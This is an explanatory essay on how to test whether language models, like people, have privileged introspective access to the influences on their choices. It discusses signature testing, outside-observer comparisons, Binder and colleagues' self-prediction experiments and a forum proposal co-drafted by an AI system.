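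A valid comparison should also cover mistakes, because many processes can produce a right answer but few produce the same unusual set of wrong ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes *signature testing*, a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues to study an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. For self-explanation, researchers would write down in advance which influences people should miss, which they should wrongly report, and how interference should change both. A model that matched people on all of this, including for the made-up symbols, would be much better evidence than one that matched only their average score.

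### Results that would count against transfer

The clearest case against transfer would be the pattern for people and model A, in which people show a margin that persists with hidden notes and the models show none. Models would then explain themselves without something that people have, so their errors would be a poor guide to human errors even if both groups made equally many.

The made-up symbols could strengthen this case. Suppose people and a model agree about which influence mattered more in 85% of familiar pairs, but in only 52% of pairs that involve a symbol, where chance agreement is 50%. If people still do better than their observers on the symbols, the agreement on familiar pairs probably came from common sense that the model had learned from human text.

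If people, models and the observers all score 95%, the questions were too easy to reveal private knowledge. If they all score 55%, people and models both seem to lack access to these influences, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory. But the human scores alone would show this about people. The models would add to this evidence only if experiments on their internal activity revealed how they produced their mistakes, and if that account correctly predicted new mistakes in people.

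Any result would apply to choices of this kind. Someone might know which features led them to choose a gadget but not why they fell out with a friend.

### A proposal from an internet forum

In August 2026 a post on an internet forum complained that research on introspection in language models had left out the observers Nisbett and Wilson used for comparison. An AI system with memory across sessions had searched the literature, analyzed it and drafted the post. Its human co-author set the scope, had the figures checked and vouched for the result. The co-authors had not run either of the two experiments they proposed.

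The complaint is based on 22 posts about language models under the forum's "introspection" tag, none of which compared a model with outside observers or tested it across separate sessions. These posts are weak evidence about research published elsewhere. Felix Binder and colleagues had already compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it in 2024.

In the researchers' main proposal, a system that keeps memories between sessions would predict its choices in a later session. Observers who have read more of its history than it retains would predict the same choices. The researchers would hide the system's predictions from it so that it can't make them come true, and leave out questions that nearly always get the same answer. They estimated about a 65% chance that the system would predict more accurately than the observers, and about a 70% chance that its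 advantage would shrink over longer intervals.

The test is strict, and giving observers more history than the system has is a good idea. The paper also distinguishes a tie between two poor scores from a tie between two good ones. But the test measures prediction, and an agent that knows it prefers safe databases can predict its next choice without knowing what decided the last one. The paper also calls the human findings settled, although people have since outperformed well-informed observers in several studies.

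They also propose testing whether a system's reports about itself affect its behavior. If a system writes that it is becoming long-winded and then shortens its answers, either the report or whatever prompted it could have caused the change. Comparing periods with and without reports doesn't show which. It would be better to block some reports at random and see whether the answers still get shorter.

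### Comparing one model with another

Binder and colleagues had two models predict the first model's behavior, such as whether it would favor a short-term or a long-term option. The second model had been trained on the first one's behavior, which made it a much better-informed observer than most experiments provide, but it predicted less accurately than the first. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that comes from internal states rather than training data.

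The first model's advantage is evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show how the model gets its predictions right. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes, the model might work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. Similarly, a person can predict whether she would buy a certain coat by imagining the shop and seeing what she feels like doing, without knowing why she bought her last one. Because the model was trained on self-prediction, the experiment also doesn't show what models can do without that training.

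*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a stricter standard from Siyuan Song and colleagues: a model has privileged access only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This would prevent researchers from comparing a model that uses a long chain of thought with an observer that makes a quick guess. But it would also allow observers to use a computer to fit weights to the choices, so for a direct comparison with people, observers should have to judge by reading.

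The observer most closely matched to a model is an exact copy of it, which creates a problem that doesn't arise with people. The copy can predict the model's choice by making the choice itself, without any information about how either model chooses. A model from another family can't do this as well, so it may predict less accurately for reasons unrelated to introspection.

Training one copy of a model to have invented preferences avoids this problem. The unchanged copy has the same general abilities but different preferences, so it would have to learn the trained copy's preferences from the choices that copy makes.

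None of the experiments described so far meets most of these requirements for both people and models. Morris and colleagues gave people's choices to well-informed observers, but only for features that people knew they were considering. Wu tested people and models on the same swapped responses but did not use observers. Atkinson and colleagues looked for the source of accurate reports, but only in models.

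Researchers could repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with one easy addition, which is to show the original GPT-4o 100 of the trained model's choices before asking it to guess that model's preferences. If the trained model still described its preferences better, researchers could then add planted influences and hidden notes. If the original did just as well, the trained model's accuracy would not be evidence of privileged access.
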